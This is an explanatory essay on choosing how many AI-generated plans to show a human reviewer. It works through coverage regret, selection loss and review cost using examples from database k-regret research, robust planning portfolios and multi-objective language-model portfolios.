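# Choosing how many alternatives to show a human reviewer

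## The choice to be made and the terms used

A program that proposes plans can produce far more than a person can read. Scheduling software returns hundreds of delivery routes in the time a manager needs to check one, and a language model will draft research hypotheses for as long as someone keeps asking. When a person makes the final choice, someone has to decide how many plans to show that reviewer. Showing more makes it more likely that a very good one is included, but it also takes more of the reviewer's time and can lead to a worse choice.

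The *generator* is the system that produces the alternatives and proposes which to show. The *candidate pool* is the set of all N alternatives it has produced. The *reviewer* is the person who examines the k alternatives shown and either picks one or rejects them all. When a reviewer sees 3 plans out of 200, k = 3 and N = 200.

The question matters in AI safety because some designs deliberately separate making plans from choosing among them. Eric Drexler, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed one such design, the open agency model. Its opposite is a single agent that forms plans internally, possibly in secret, and then acts on them. In an open agency, generative models produce diverse plans on request, separate systems criticise and compare the plans, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets. Most of the generated plans are discarded.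 A follow-up, *Role Architectures*, assigns the decision to people ("choice is a human function"), while AI systems support them by evaluating and explaining the options. Drexler points out that the pattern already fits ordinary tasks such as travel planning.

Neither text specifies how many plans (k) the human should see, although the safety argument depends on this number. If k = 1, the generator does nearly all of the choosing and the person can only approve or refuse its plan, while a person shown 200 plans will skim them.

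Scientists face the same shortage of attention. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes AI agents that make ideas abundant and cheap, while testing them remains slow and expensive. One agent, Co-Scientist, gave the microbiologist José Penadés five ranked explanations of how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. The top one matched an unpublished result that had taken his team most of a decade. Gary Peltz at Stanford, who was looking for existing drugs to treat liver scarring, got three candidates, and two of them worked in live human liver cells. For Penadés, k = 1 would have been enough, but nobody could have known that without already having the answer. If Peltz had received only one candidate, it might have been the one that didn't work.

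### A delivery firm with 200 plans

Suppose a delivery firm's generator has produced 200 route plans and scored each on cost, speed and emissions. No plan is best on all three, and the reviewer, the firm's operations manager, has never told the generator how much extra cost a cut in emissions would justify. The right plan is worth $100,000 to the firm. This sum, the value that depends on choosing well, is called the *stakes* and written V.

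The manager needs two hours to review a plan properly, at $150 an hour, so each plan shown adds $300 to the *review cost*. Three plans cost $900. All 200 would cost $60,000 and take 400 hours, or ten full working weeks. The flat price per plan is a simplification with a precedent in Stigler (1961), *The Economics of Information*, which took a shopper's cost of search as roughly proportional to the number of sellers approached, "for the chief cost is time". The manager can't safely save time by reading summaries instead. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads work on Co-Scientist, told Google DeepMind that one invented claim on page 10 of an output can invalidate all of it.

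Now let the generator show three plans. The best plan in the pool, judged by what the manager actually cares about, is worth the full $100,000. It is not among the three. The best of those is worth $94,000, and the manager, misreading a fuel estimate, takes another that is worth $91,000. *Regret* is the value of the best candidate in the pool minus the value of the one obtained, here $9,000. It has two parts with different causes:

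- *Coverage regret* is what remains even if the reviewer picks the best of the k shown. Here it is $6,000, and only a better or larger set could have reduced it.
- *Selection loss* is the further loss when the reviewer does not pick the best of the k shown. Here it is $3,000, and a larger set might well have increased it.

The *regret ratio* is regret divided by the value of the best candidate in the pool. It ranges from 0 to 1, and in this case it is 0.09.

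The quantity to minimize is the sum of the two losses and the cost of reviewing:

total loss = coverage regret + selection loss + review cost

For the manager's three plans, the total is $6,000 + $3,000 + $900 = $9,900. This excludes the cost of generating the pool, which the firm has already paid whatever the value of k. If the generator only adds plans to the set as k increases, coverage regret cannot rise, but review cost must rise. Selection loss is harder to predict. It is zero at k = 1 unless the reviewer rejects a plan worth having, but experiments with people are needed to determine how it changes at larger k.

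Regret measures the loss relative to the best plan in the pool, so a reviewer who picks the best of 200 bad plans has zero regret. Choosing k well does not improve the plans that the generator produces.

The last term is *spread*, meaning how much the candidates differ, either in value or in kind. Spread in value is usually a standard deviation. If the values follow a bell curve and about two thirds of the plans are worth within $5,000 of the average, the standard deviation is about $5,000. Plans can differ in kind even when their spread in value is zero. For example, two plans may each be worth $95,000, but one sends electric vans out at night and the other sends diesel trucks out by day.

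### The best of k draws

The *regret curve* plots coverage regret against k. The simplest version assumes that the values of the plans follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) and that the generator has no information about which ones the manager would prefer, so it shows k at random. The curve then depends on how good the best of k independent draws is on average. Stigler published the answer for k up to 10, for a buyer who asks k sellers for a price and takes the lowest. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the same numbers hold for the highest of k values.

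To turn them into coverage regret one also needs the expected value of the best plan in the whole pool. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general formula, which for the largest of n draws reduces to

n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. The formula weights each possible value x of one draw by φ(x) and by the chance that the other n − 1 draws all fall below x, then multiplies the total by n because any draw could be the largest. For n = 200 the result is about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean.

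| Plans shown (k) | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Added by the last plan | Coverage regret left, pool of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 2.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.13 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.07 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.05 | 1.21 |

The second plan adds ten times as much as the tenth, for two reasons. A new draw helps only if it beats every earlier one. All k draws are equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest is best is 1 in k, which is a half for the second draw and a tenth for the tenth. The average improvement also shrinks, because the best score so far keeps rising. When the second draw beats the first, it does so by 1.13 standard deviations on average; when the tenth beats all earlier draws, it exceeds the best of them by 0.54 on average. Multiplying the chance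 by the average improvement gives the third column of the table.

Further enquiries also save less and less when prices don't follow a bell curve. In a simpler example from Stigler, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. The expected lowest price is $2.50 after one seller, $2.25 after two and $2.125 after three, so each further enquiry saves half as much as the one before. A proof that the economist Robert Solow pointed out to Stigler extends this pattern of shrinking savings to random samples from any distribution.

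It takes eight random plans to recover half of the 2.75 standard deviations, and showing ten still leaves a shortfall of 1.21. A generator will do better if its scores carry some information about what the manager wants, because it can leave out the obviously poor plans. But the table assumes independent draws, and 200 plans from one generator may include many near-copies. If they do, showing ten helps much less than the last row suggests.

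The dollar gain from each added plan scales with the standard deviation. For each $1,000 of standard deviation, the second plan adds $564 and the tenth adds $54, while reading each plan costs a constant $300. The section "Combining the two curves to set k" covers the resulting choice of k.

### Worst-case and average regret

The best-of-k table represents a plan's value as one number, but that number depends on the reviewer's preferences. Generating useful plans is hard mainly because those preferences are unknown. A set of three plans may be excellent for a manager who cares about speed and useless for one who cares about emissions.

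Database researchers gave this problem its standard form. *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases* (Nanongkai, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of a dealer who has five cars but shows a customer only two, a Toyota Prius and a Honda Civic Hybrid. One possible customer, Alice, puts a weight of 0.2 on miles per gallon and 0.8 on horsepower. With those weights, the best of the five cars scores 165.4 and the better of the two shown scores 117.4. Alice's regret is the difference, 48, and her regret ratio is that difference divided by the best score, or 0.29. For customers who put weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on miles per gallon, and the rest on horsepower, the regret ratios are 0.24, 0.17 and 0.05.

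*Worst-case regret* is the largest of these figures across every preference the reviewer might have, here 0.29. *Average regret* is the mean of these figures, weighted by how likely each preference is. It is 0.19 if the four customers are equally likely.

The two measures can recommend different sets. Zeighami and Wong (2018), in *Finding Average Regret Ratio Minimizing Set in Database*, illustrate their definitions with four travellers and four hotels:

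| Hotel | Value to Alex | Value to Jerry | Value to Tom | Value to Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shangri-La | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Hilton | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Holiday Inn | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Intercontinental | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |

Suppose a booking site can show only one hotel and does not know which of the four is looking. It should show the Shangri-La to minimize average regret, with an average regret ratio of 0.36. It should show the Intercontinental to minimize worst-case regret, with a worst-case ratio of 0.78 but a higher average of 0.49. If the site can show two hotels, the Shangri-La and the Hilton are the best pair on both measures, with an average regret ratio of 0.08 and a worst-case ratio of 0.22.

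The best pair does not include the Intercontinental, which was the best single hotel in the worst case. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) makes the general point that a larger set never has higher worst-case regret, but adding one option at a time does not always lead to the best set of a given size. A generator that moves from k = 1 to k = 2 may therefore have to replace the plan it was already showing.

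Diminishing returns are also less reliable for worst-case regret. Zeighami and Wong proved that adding an option to a set lowers average regret by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the first. In the hotel example, adding the Hilton to the Holiday Inn alone cuts average regret by 0.40, and adding it to the Holiday Inn and the Shangri-La together cuts it by 0.28. But the same additions cut worst-case regret by 0.50 and 0.70, because Sam is badly served until the Hilton is added, and in the smaller set Jerry's loss then limits the improvement. Someone watching worst-case regret could therefore see a small gain from one extra option and stop just before an option that would bring a large gain.

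Worst-case regret is easy to confuse with *maximin*, the pessimist's rule, which selects the action whose worst outcome is least bad in absolute terms. Minimax regret, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, compares each outcome with the best achievable in the same circumstances, and the two rules agree only in special cases. If fuel prices double, for example, every delivery plan does badly. Maximin judges a plan by its full loss, while regret includes only what a different plan would have saved.

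Average regret is the more natural measure for setting k when someone can estimate how likely each preference is. Review cost is certain, so adding it to the average loss gives an expected total in dollars. Zeighami and Wong suggest estimating the likelihoods from past ratings and activity logs, and a delivery firm could likewise use the manager's earlier choices. They also object to worst-case regret because one improbable preference can make a set look bad even when it suits nearly everybody. Worst-case regret is the better guide when there is no such record or when a single bad outcome would be intolerable. It then gives an upper bound on coverage regret rather than a forecast.

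Both measures drop to zero at k = 1 if the generator knows the reviewer's preferences exactly and can value the plans correctly. A site that knew the traveller was Tom would show only the Hilton. A second hotel could not reduce a regret of zero, and it would take up Tom's time and give him a chance to pick wrongly. *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* gives uncertainty about a user's true preferences as the reason for presenting several recommendations at once.

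Uncertainty about the world can have the same effect. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers a rescue team that must prepare its plans before it learns which routes a disaster has blocked. The team keeps k small because it has to train for each plan and get it approved. Once it knows the damage, it uses the plan that fits. The delivery manager faces some of this uncertainty too. Even a generator with the manager's exact weights for cost, speed and emissions could rank the wrong plan first if its traffic forecast were off, and a second plan would then again be useful.

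## How regret falls with set size in database research

The best-of-k table described a generator that shows plans at random. A generator that has scores for each plan's cost, speed and emissions can instead pick plans that suit different tastes. The car dealer example of Nanongkai and colleagues illustrates the general problem of choosing which k records a database should return so that every user finds among them one nearly as good as their favourite in the whole database table. Here the database table is the candidate pool, and each record is a candidate.

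"Every user" means everyone with a *linear utility*. Each record has d numerical attributes, with higher numbers better. A record's value to a user is the weighted sum of its attributes, as it was for Alice, with nonnegative weights. For the delivery manager, d = 3. The aim is to choose the k records that minimize the worst-case regret ratio over all possible weights.

Two older kinds of database query also deal with competing attributes. A *top-k query* returns the highest-scoring records but needs the user's weights in advance. A *skyline query* needs no weights and returns every record that no other record dominates. One record dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The skyline leaves no regret, but it can be very long, and a manager who can't read that many plans has to accept some regret. In *Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing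 Sets*, Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2017) report 200 skyline records in a table of 21,961 basketball records and 1,183 in a table of 178,080 ocean measurements.

The papers use the term "k-regret" in two ways. For Nanongkai and colleagues, k is the number of records shown. Agarwal and colleagues follow a later usage in which k is a rank and r is the number of records shown, and the best record shown has to come close to each user's k-th favourite. In their tests on a table of colour images, coming close to everyone's favourite took up to 3.5 times as many records as coming close to everyone's tenth favourite. In all the formulas below, k is the number of records shown, and regret is measured against each user's favourite.

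### Two attributes

The simplest case needs only school trigonometry. Suppose each plan has a score for speed and a score for low emissions, and the plans fill a quarter circle of radius 1, running from a plan that scores 1 on speed and 0 on emissions to a plan with the opposite scores. The plan at angle θ scores cos θ on speed and sin θ on emissions. An angle α describes the reviewer's weights in the same way, with cos α on speed and sin α on emissions. The value of the plan to that reviewer is then

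cos α cos θ + sin α sin θ = cos(θ − α)

The reviewer's favourite is the plan at θ = α, which is worth 1. Any other plan has a regret ratio of 1 minus the cosine of the angle between it and the favourite. To keep the worst case small, the generator must leave no weighting far from a shown plan. It can do this by dividing the quarter circle into k equal arcs and showing the plan in the middle of each. The hardest weighting to serve lies at the edge of an arc, π/4k radians from the nearest shown plan, so

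worst-case regret ratio = 1 − cos(π/4k)

No other placement does better. If each plan covers the weightings within an angle δ on either side, k plans cover at most 2kδ in total, and this must be at least π/2.

| Plans shown (k) | Largest angle to a shown plan | Worst-case regret ratio | Average regret ratio, all angles equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 29.3% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 22.5° | 7.6% | 2.6% |
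| 3 | 15° | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 11.25° | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 4.5° | 0.3% | 0.1% |

If the best plan is worth $100,000, adding a second plan to the set lowers the worst-case regret by $21,700, a third by $4,200 and a fourth by $1,500.

For small angles, 1 − cos δ is close to δ²/2, so the worst-case regret ratio is roughly 0.31/k², and doubling k divides it by four. Random draws from a bell curve improved much more slowly, with 44% of the pool's advantage over an average plan still missing after ten plans. Regret falls faster here because the generator uses the scores to choose plans that each suit a different group of weightings.

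Nanongkai and colleagues used the quarter circle to prove a limit on what any method can achieve. Their proof also counts the gaps at the two ends of the arc, so it gives a slightly lower figure, 1 − cos(π/(4(k + 1))). Either figure implies that, with two attributes, no method can guarantee a regret ratio that shrinks faster than 1/k² on every table.

### More attributes

Nanongkai and colleagues also proved an upper bound, by dividing the table into boxes. First show the record that is best on each attribute except the last. Then cut the range of each of those d − 1 attributes into t equal intervals, which makes t^(d−1) boxes, and from each box show the record that is best on the last attribute. A user whose favourite is missing can take the record shown from the same box. It is at least as good on the last attribute and at most one interval worse on each of the others. This gives

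worst-case regret ratio ≤ (d − 1)/(t + d − 1)

where t is the largest whole number for which t^(d−1) is no more than k − d + 1. With two attributes the bound is simply 1/k, so ten records guarantee a regret ratio of 10% or less. The size of the table does not appear in the formula. A pool of a million plans needs no more shown than a pool of 200 for the same guarantee.

The bound requires k to be at least d. Suppose each plan excels on a different attribute and scores close to zero on the rest. If the generator shows fewer than d plans, it leaves out the only good plan for at least one attribute, and someone who cares only about that attribute has a regret ratio close to 1.

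The two-attribute guarantee of 10% at k = 10 is far above the quarter circle's 0.3%, and later work closed most of this gap. Agarwal and colleagues, and independently Cao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *k-Regret Minimizing Set*, found methods whose regret ratio is of order k^(−2/(d−1)). Xie, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient k-Regret Query Algorithm with Restriction-free Bound for any Dimensionality*, gave the matching lower bound. For any d and k there is a table on which every set of k records has a worst-case regret ratio of at least

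(1/8)(2k)^(−2/(d−1))

The exponent is therefore settled, and no method can improve on it for all tables.

The quarter circle helps to explain the exponent. Regret at an angle δ from the nearest shown plan is proportional to δ². With two attributes, the weightings form a line of angles, so halving δ takes twice as many plans; with three, they form a surface, so it takes four times as many. In general, k grows as 1/δ^(d−1), so δ shrinks as k^(−1/(d−1)) and regret shrinks as k^(−2/(d−1)).

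| Attributes (d) | Regret shrinks as | k must grow by, to halve regret | From 10 plans, number needed to halve regret | From 10 plans, number needed to cut regret to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/k² | 1.4 times | 14 | 32 |
| 3 | 1/k | 2 times | 20 | 100 |
| 5 | 1/k^(1/2) | 4 times | 40 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 1/k^(1/4) | 16 times | 160 | 100,000 |

If plans are scored on three attributes (cost, speed and emissions), the delivery manager would have to read twice as many plans to halve the regret. If the firm also scored plans on driver overtime and vehicle wear, the manager would have to read four times as many to halve it. Removing an attribute can therefore help more than showing extra plans. For example, the firm could set a fixed limit on emissions and discard every plan that exceeded it, which would leave only cost and speed to trade off.

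The power law gives the shape of the curve but little information about its height at small k. Xie and colleagues calculated that, with six attributes, one of the earlier proofs gives a usable bound only when k is at least ten million. Their own method, Sphere, has a bound below 1 whenever k is at least d, but the bound is loose. With seven attributes and 14 records, it guarantees only a regret ratio of at most 86%.

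### Measured curves

Regret on actual datasets is much lower than the guarantees. Each row of the next table compares a measured worst-case regret ratio with the guarantee from the box construction and with Xie and colleagues' lower bound for the hardest possible dataset.

| Data | d | k | Measured | Guarantee | Lower bound, hardest table | Source of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 2 | 10 | 0.28% | 10% | 0.03% | Xie and colleagues |
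| Synthetic tables | 6 | 20 | 16% or less | 83% | 2.9% | Nanongkai and colleagues |
| US household finances | 7 | 14 | 14% | 86% | 4.1% | Xie and colleagues |
| US household finances | 7 | 20 | under 10% | 86% | 3.7% | Xie and colleagues |
| US household finances | 7 | 40 | close to 0 | 86% | 2.9% | Xie and colleagues |
| Colour images | 9 | 10 | almost 17% | 89% | 5.9% | Nanongkai and colleagues |

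In the household table, 40 of the 1,048,576 records were enough to bring the regret close to zero. That regret is below the lower bound for seven attributes because the bound is for the hardest table, and household finances are easier. In most real tables, few records are anyone's favourite, and a set that contains all of those has no regret.

The regret curve also depends on how the generator picks its k records. At k = 14 on the household table, regret was 14% with Sphere and 22% with the greedy method of Nanongkai and colleagues, which repeatedly adds the record whose absence causes the largest regret. The box construction, despite its guarantee, still had a regret of 40% or more with 40 records. A firm that measures its own regret curve has to do so with the selection method it will use in practice.

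Delivery plans are probably harder than household finances, because cheap routes tend to be slow, and tables are difficult when strength on one attribute goes with weakness on another. On synthetic tables of this kind with six attributes, the greedy method left a regret ratio of nearly 25% at k = 10, and Sphere left 11% at k = 12. On tables where the attributes rise and fall together, most of the methods that Xie and colleagues tested left no regret beyond k = 30.

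Nanongkai and colleagues concluded from their experiments that, as a rule of thumb, showing about twice as many records as there are attributes keeps the worst-case regret ratio below 20%. For the delivery manager, this would mean six plans. The rule is based on a few tables, none of which contained delivery plans, so it is a starting point for a firm without its own measurements.

### Fixing the regret and finding the smallest k

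Wang, Mathioudakis and colleagues (2020), in *GRMR*, instead set a limit on the relative loss and look for the smallest set that stays within it for every possible ranking of the records. A firm might decide that no manager should lose more than 5% and then look for the smallest k that achieves this.

On the quarter circle, the number of plans needed is π/(4 arccos(1 − ε)), rounded up, where ε is the tolerated regret ratio. A tolerance of 10% needs two plans, 5% needs three, 1% needs six and 0.1% needs 18. With d attributes, Agarwal and colleagues proved that a set of order 1/ε^((d−1)/2) is enough for a table of any size. This is the same power law, solved for the set size k. On the household table, a tolerance of 10% needs at most 20 records.

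A program that solves one version of the problem can solve the other by trying different values. Finding the exact answer is fast with two attributes, but Cao and colleagues proved that with three or more the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. When k is small, a computer can still check every set, since a pool of 200 plans contains only 1,313,400 sets of three. The same pool contains more than 10¹⁶ sets of ten, so for sets that large the generator needs an approximate method. Agarwal and colleagues propose one that may return somewhat more records than necessary and up to twice the tolerated regret.

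Fixing the regret puts no limit on k, which is a drawback when a human must review the set. Xiao and Li (2021), in *Rank-Regret Minimization*, raise this objection to a related problem, in which the user fixes how far down their own ranking the best shown record may fall. The resulting set may contain thousands of records, and they write that its size "represents the effort required by the user to make a decision". Under the power law, a firm whose plans have nine attributes may have to show 16 times as many of them if it tightens its tolerance from 10% to 5%.

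### Average regret, rank regret and multiplicative utilities

Average regret is lower than worst-case regret. On the quarter circle, the average regret ratio is about a third of the worst-case ratio and also shrinks as 1/k². The difference can be much larger on real data. On all three real tables that Agarwal and colleagues tested, 95% of the weightings had no regret, so the worst-case figure described only a small minority of possible users.

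Zeighami and Wong tested whether people prefer sets chosen for low average regret. They selected three sets of five players from a table of 664 basketball players with 22 statistics each. One set minimized average regret, one minimized worst-case regret, and one maximized the chance of including a user's exact favourite. They then asked 702 people with some knowledge of basketball which set had the better players. The average-regret set won 56% of the votes, the favourite-based set 27% and the worst-case set 17%. This is weak evidence about regret, since the winning set also contained more famous players and participants didn't have to choose a player for a purpose of their own. The result does fit Zeighami and Wong's objection that worst-case regret gives too much influence to improbable preferences.

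A generator can estimate the average by drawing weightings at random from an assumed distribution and averaging their regret ratios. About 10,000 draws are enough to come within 0.03 of the true average with 95% confidence, according to Zeighami and Wong's formula.

*Rank regret* measures the best shown record by its position in the user's ranking of the whole table, rather than by its value. Xiao and Li argue that people understand ranks better than regret ratios, which can look small even when the record is a poor one. For example, a wine rated just below 80 on a 100-point scale has a regret ratio of only about 0.2, but shops almost never stock wines rated that low.

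Regret ratios also depend on where a scale starts. Changing miles per gallon to kilometres per litre doesn't affect them, but adding a constant to every value of an attribute does. In an example with seven records, Xiao and Li added 4 to every value of one attribute, and the record that minimized the worst-case regret ratio changed to the one that scored lowest on that attribute. The delivery firm would have this problem with cost. Lower cost is better, so the generator has to turn cost into a saving from some reference price, and the choice of reference price changes the ratios. Regret in dollars avoids this problem, because adding the same amount to every plan doesn't change the differences between plans.

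Ranks are unaffected by such shifts, but they have no guarantee that is independent of N. Xiao and Li proved that on some tables every set of k records has a rank regret of order N/k. Suppose 200 plans lie evenly along the quarter circle and the generator shows four, in the middles of equal arcs. For the worst-served reviewer, the best plan shown ranks about 50th. With 2,000 plans it ranks about 500th, but in both cases it is worth only 1.9% less than that reviewer's favourite. A generator that produces many near-copies of a good plan can therefore make rank regret large while hardly anyone loses any value. If the scores correspond to money, value is the more useful measure for setting k, because the loss has to be compared with the cost of reviewing.

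The third variation changes the utilities. In a linear utility, an extra unit of speed is worth the same whether a plan is slow or already fast. Qi, Zuo and colleagues (2018), in *K-Regret Queries Using Multiplicative Utility Functions*, argue that this is often unrealistic because 4 GB of extra memory greatly improves an old home computer but makes no noticeable difference to a large server. They instead raise each attribute to a power that reflects its importance, then multiply the results. A very low score on one attribute therefore lowers the whole value, even if the other scores are high.

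A set that leaves no regret under linear utility functions can leave the maximum regret under multiplicative ones. Suppose one plan scores 1 on speed and 0 on emissions, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. No linear weighting ranks the third plan first, so showing only the first two leaves zero regret. A reviewer who multiplies the scores gives both of those plans a value of 0, so the pair has a regret ratio of 100% for that reviewer.

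For multiplicative utilities, Qi and colleagues proved an upper bound on regret of order ln(1 + 1/k^(1/(d−1))) and a lower bound of order 1/k². The upper bound leaves out a constant factor. With two attributes, a factor of 1 and k − 1 intervals as in the box construction, it is about 41% at k = 3 and 5% at k = 20, compared with 33% and 5% for the 1/k bound for linear utilities. Allowing for multiplicative tastes therefore raises the bound only modestly, as long as the generator accounts for them when choosing its set.

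### Conditions behind the curves

All these curves measure regret only on the listed attributes. If the manager also cares whether drivers will accept a route, and no column records this, the generator may discard the only acceptable plan because another dominates it on cost, speed and emissions. The measured regret would still be zero. The bounds also hold only for the family of utilities used to derive them, as the balanced plan showed. Omitting an attribute or assuming the wrong family of utilities makes the curve too low, and showing more plans from the same calculation may not correct this.

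The curves also assume that the user finds the best of the k records without effort or mistakes, so selection loss and review cost are both zero and a larger k never does harm. That is reasonable for a program comparing rows in a table. But while 40 household records brought regret close to zero, reviewing 40 delivery plans would take the manager 80 hours and cost the firm $12,000.

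## How regret falls with set size in planning and optimization

A planning system can compute a new plan for any situation it can model, whereas a database can return only the records it holds. The pool of candidate plans so has no natural limit, and the generator has to select a few situations to plan for. Besides the reviewer's preferences, the state of the world may also be unknown, such as tomorrow's traffic.

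### Policies for an unknown environment

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state a system can be in, such as how hard to cool a server room at each temperature. The best policy depends on the environment, meaning the probability that each action leads to each next state. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study the case where the designer knows only the range those probabilities lie in. The designer prepares k policies in advance, and a selector picks among them as evidence about the environment comes in.

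Let V*(u) be the value of the best possible policy in environment u, and V(π, u) the value of policy π there. The regret of a set Π is

max over u of [V*(u) − max over π in Π of V(π, u)]

The least regret achievable with k policies, written ρₖ, is the smallest value of this expression over all sets of at most k policies. It is worst-case coverage regret with environments in place of preferences.

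One example is an actuator, a device that turns a control signal into motion, with an unknown slip p between 0 and 1. An engineer can calibrate it to any of nine settings, c = 0, 1/8, 2/8, ..., 1, and it then works with probability 1 − (p − c)². The best single setting is 1/2, with a regret of 1/4 when the slip is 0 or 1. The set {0, 1/2, 1} has a regret of 1/16, and {0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1} has a regret of 1/64.

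Both sets use two of their settings at the ends of the range. If the engineer can place k settings freely, the best places are the midpoints of k equal intervals. Every slip is then within 1/(2k) of a setting, and the regret is 1/(4k²). Two settings at 1/4 and 3/4 therefore do as well as the set of three, and four well-placed settings do as well as the set of five. Regret falls at the same rate as on the quarter circle, because here too one number is unknown and the loss grows with the square of the distance.

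The settings 1/4 and 3/4 each have a regret of 9/16 when shown alone, more than twice that of 1/2, but showing both lowers the regret to 1/16. A generator that ranked policies individually and showed the top two would miss this pair.

Engelen and colleagues prove that even checking the regret of a given set is intractable in general, so they use a shortcut in their experiments. They divide the range of each of two unknown parameters into ten, giving 100 cells, and compute the best policy for the middle of each cell. They then score every policy on every cell, cluster the policies with similar scores, and keep one from each of k clusters.

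One test is a data centre whose controller trades energy use against overheating, humidity and a backlog of jobs, without knowing how well the cooling works or how strongly outside conditions counteract it. The other is a drone that has to reach a landing pad. The drone risks wind on a low route and loss of altitude on a high one, and its designer doesn't know the probability of either. Regret for the drone is the loss in the probability of landing, with later landings counting slightly less. The drone test comes in three sizes.

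| Policies (k) | Data centre | Drone, 98 states | Drone, 358 states | Drone, 1,813 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.28 | 0.053 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 3.86 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 2.79 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 1.79 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Each value in the table is the largest regret in 1,000 sampled environments, averaged over three runs. The true worst case for each set may be somewhat higher. The least achievable regret ρₖ may be lower than these values, since clustering does not search for the best set.

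The selector's task gets harder as the set grows. Engelen and colleagues let a standard trial-and-error algorithm run the policies in a hidden environment, one trial of 100 steps at a time. After 10,000 trials in the data centre, only about half of the runs had identified the best of ten policies. However, the runs lost very little value, because the policies the algorithm confused were almost equally good. A manager can't try each delivery plan a thousand times, and people have their own difficulties finding the best option, but confusing two plans of almost equal value still causes almost no selection loss.

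### Portfolios of language models

Developers train language models towards several goals at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, and the right balance differs between users and applications. Training a separate model for every balance would be far too expensive. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) look for a small set of models that contains a nearly optimal one for every balance. They propose a use similar to the reviewer's problem, in which a developer who can't specify the right balance in advance could compare finished models instead, and a small set would leave fewer for people to review.

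With d rewards and weights w that sum to 1, the value of a model π is

J(π, w) = w₁r₁(π) + … + w_d r_d(π) − f(π)

where rᵢ(π) is the model's average reward of type i and f(π) is a penalty for moving away from the original model. A set is an (ε, δ)-approximate portfolio if, for every w, it contains a model worth at least (1 − ε) times the best achievable value, minus δ. When δ is 0, the smallest ε that satisfies this is the worst-case regret ratio.

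Their algorithm, PALM, works in three steps:

1. It lays a grid over the possible weights. Neighbouring points differ by a constant ratio, except near zero, where a constant ratio would need endlessly many points and PALM uses a fixed step.
2. It trains models only where it has to. PALM can't know the best value at a grid point without training a model there, but it can calculate an upper limit. For example, the best value at a mixture of two weightings is never more than the same mixture of their two best values. If an existing model comes close enough to the limit, PALM skips the training. Otherwise it trains a model for the point with the largest shortfall.
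3. It prunes the set, keeping a small number of models that still cover the whole grid.

Kim and colleagues prove that the final set has at most

d × (2 + (6/μ) ln(1/α))^(d−1)

models, where μ and α are the tolerances for relative and absolute error. For three rewards and both tolerances at 0.1, this is 3 × 140.2², or about 59,000 models. Even so, the guarantee at these settings is empty. It allows ε to be 0.2 and δ to be at least 0.9 times the largest total reward that any model can collect, so the permitted loss exceeds the entire value of the best model. Reducing α to 0.01 brings that part of δ down to 0.09 times the largest total reward, but raises the limit to about 232,000 models.

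The sets in the experiments had at most six. Kim and colleagues used small open models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and measured the worst regret ratio over 20 to 200 test weightings:

| Task | Rewards (d) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 2 | 7.8% | 2.5% | 2.3% | – | – | – |
| Safety | 2 | 44.5% | 5.4% | 1.6% | 0.04% | – | – |
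| Helpful, harmless and humorous assistant | 3 | – | – | 3.5% | 3.4% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| General response quality | 4 | – | 17.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% | 6.8% | – |

In the safety and assistant tasks, PALM blended existing models instead of training new ones. Each blend combined the predictions of models trained on one reward each, in proportion to the weights. For the assistant with three rewards, PALM started from a grid of 61 points, tried 14 blends and kept six. The grid was small because the tolerances were looser than 0.1. PALM kept far fewer blends than grid points because one blend often serves many weightings well.

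Spacing the weights evenly was usually worse than choosing them with PALM. On general response quality, two evenly spaced models left a regret ratio of 49%, compared with PALM's 17.6%. Even spacing can also produce models that behave almost identically. When Kim and colleagues asked models from the safety task whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the blend with equal weights gave almost the same answer as a model with all its weight on one reward, so the three evenly spaced models gave a reviewer only two distinct behaviours to choose from. PALM's blend, with weights of 0.70 and 0.30, gave a clearly different answer.

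Kim and colleagues chose the four rewards in the last row from a list of 19 because those four overlapped little. When they tested the same sets on weightings of all 19, the regret rose only moderately. Under the k^(−2/(d−1)) law from database research, halving the regret with 19 independent attributes could take 512 times as many options. Correlated attributes add much less difficulty, so a long list of criteria does not by itself require a large k.

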